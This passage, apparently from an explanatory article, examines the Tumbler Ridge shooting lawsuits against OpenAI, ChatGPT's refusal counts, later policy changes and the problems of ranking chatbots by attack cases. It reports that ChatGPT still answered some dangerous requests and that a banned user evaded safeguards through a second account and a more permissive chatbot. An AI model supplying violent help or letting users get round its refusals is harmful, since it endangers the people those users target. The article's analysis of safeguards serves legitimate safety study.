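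OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those are large numbers, but they leave out how many dangerous requests it answered. If it refused a share r of them, the number it answered would be 1,800 × (1 − r) / r:

| Share of dangerous requests refused | Answers given alongside 1,800 refusals |
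|---|---|
| 99% | 18 |
| 95% | 95 |
| 90% | 200 |
| 80% | 450 |

A refusal rate of 95% would put ChatGPT near the top of most of the tests described earlier, but she would still have received 95 answers. Hardly any ordinary user triggers 1,800 refusals, so a company that counted refusals for each account would have had a strong reason to look at hers.

### A user who left

The families also allege that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. In a reply that bears on engagement, OpenAI says that after a run of safe completions, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

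Ahmed's explanation assumes that refusals drive people away, and OpenAI says they drove this user away. Kireyev's data couldn't show whether users left for good. One user's case can't settle that, and OpenAI is telling the story in its own defence. Still, in this account OpenAI lost a user because of its safeguards and cited the loss as proof that they worked.

It also shows the limits of one chatbot's refusals. If she did move to a more permissive product, ChatGPT's stricter replies may have changed only where she got her answers. The differences between chatbots therefore matter beyond the users of the most permissive ones, because anyone who is refused can try another app.

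These messages must have come from the second account, because OpenAI had closed the first in June. The model was evidently detecting dangerous requests from a user the company had already banned, but nobody at OpenAI connected the two accounts until after the shooting.

### What changed afterwards

Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI said it had already changed its rules so that messages like hers would now go to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also promised further steps. DW reports that Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police, and that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI's later changes include the safety summaries that carry warnings between conversations and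 the October limits on what teenagers can learn about weapons.

Most of these changes affect the product and its reviewers rather than the model's training. This fits the case, in which the model often refused and the company's larger failures came after it had flagged the user. But many people write about violence they will never commit, and the lower threshold for calling the police means that officers will now visit some of them.

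The lawsuits are unresolved. British Columbia and the local school district have joined the victims and their families in suing, and OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss all 41 cases, according to News Made Clear's *Court papers describe alleged ChatGPT exchanges before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that the plaintiffs haven't explained how ChatGPT's replies led to the deaths. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also rejects any comparison with a psychotherapist, who may have to warn others when a patient threatens an identifiable person. If the court agrees that there was no duty, OpenAI could win without a ruling on whether the replies were acceptable.

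### Counting the cases

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though "linked to" is a much weaker claim than "caused by". The count includes plots as well as completed attacks, and it is probably out of date. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about the organisation's benchmark, notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges.

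ChatGPT appears in nearly all the best-known cases, but that doesn't show it is the most dangerous chatbot, because a chatbot with more users can appear in more cases even if it refuses more often. Suppose one app has 800 million users and another has 20 million, and one in every 10 million users plans an attack and asks the app for help. That makes 80 planners on the first app and two on the second. If the first app helps 30% of them and the second helps 90%, the first will still have about 24 cases and the second about two. These numbers are invented, but any ranking of chatbots by news reports would have this problem.

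Investigators also look first where they expect to find evidence. A company that keeps logs, searches them after an attack and gives them to police will appear in more cases than one that doesn't. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer may leave no log with any company.

It is even harder to know what a refusal would have changed. In an undated article, GNET, an academic network that studies extremists' use of technology, found no public case in which generative AI had supplied something hard to get by other means. That finding is somewhat less reassuring in light of Tumbler Ridge and GAO's test, because a chatbot can also save time, organise a plan or make an isolated person feel understood. GNET argues in another article that ordinary chatbots can shape a user's grievances and intentions even when no extremist is directing the conversation. That is plausible, but we can't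 tell from a log what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

When a chatbot talks someone out of an attack, it leaves hardly any trace, because no one files a lawsuit or writes a news story about it. If Claude's attempts to discourage violence ever worked on a real person, Anthropic probably wouldn't know.

The full Tumbler Ridge logs could help researchers compare chatbots, though not explain why they differ. The court has not yet decided how much of the logs to release. Researchers with secure access could send the user's messages to several companies' chatbots, using the models available in 2025 where they still exist, and record which refused, answered or tried to stop her. Unlike CCDH's scripts, the messages would come from someone who went on to carry out an attack.
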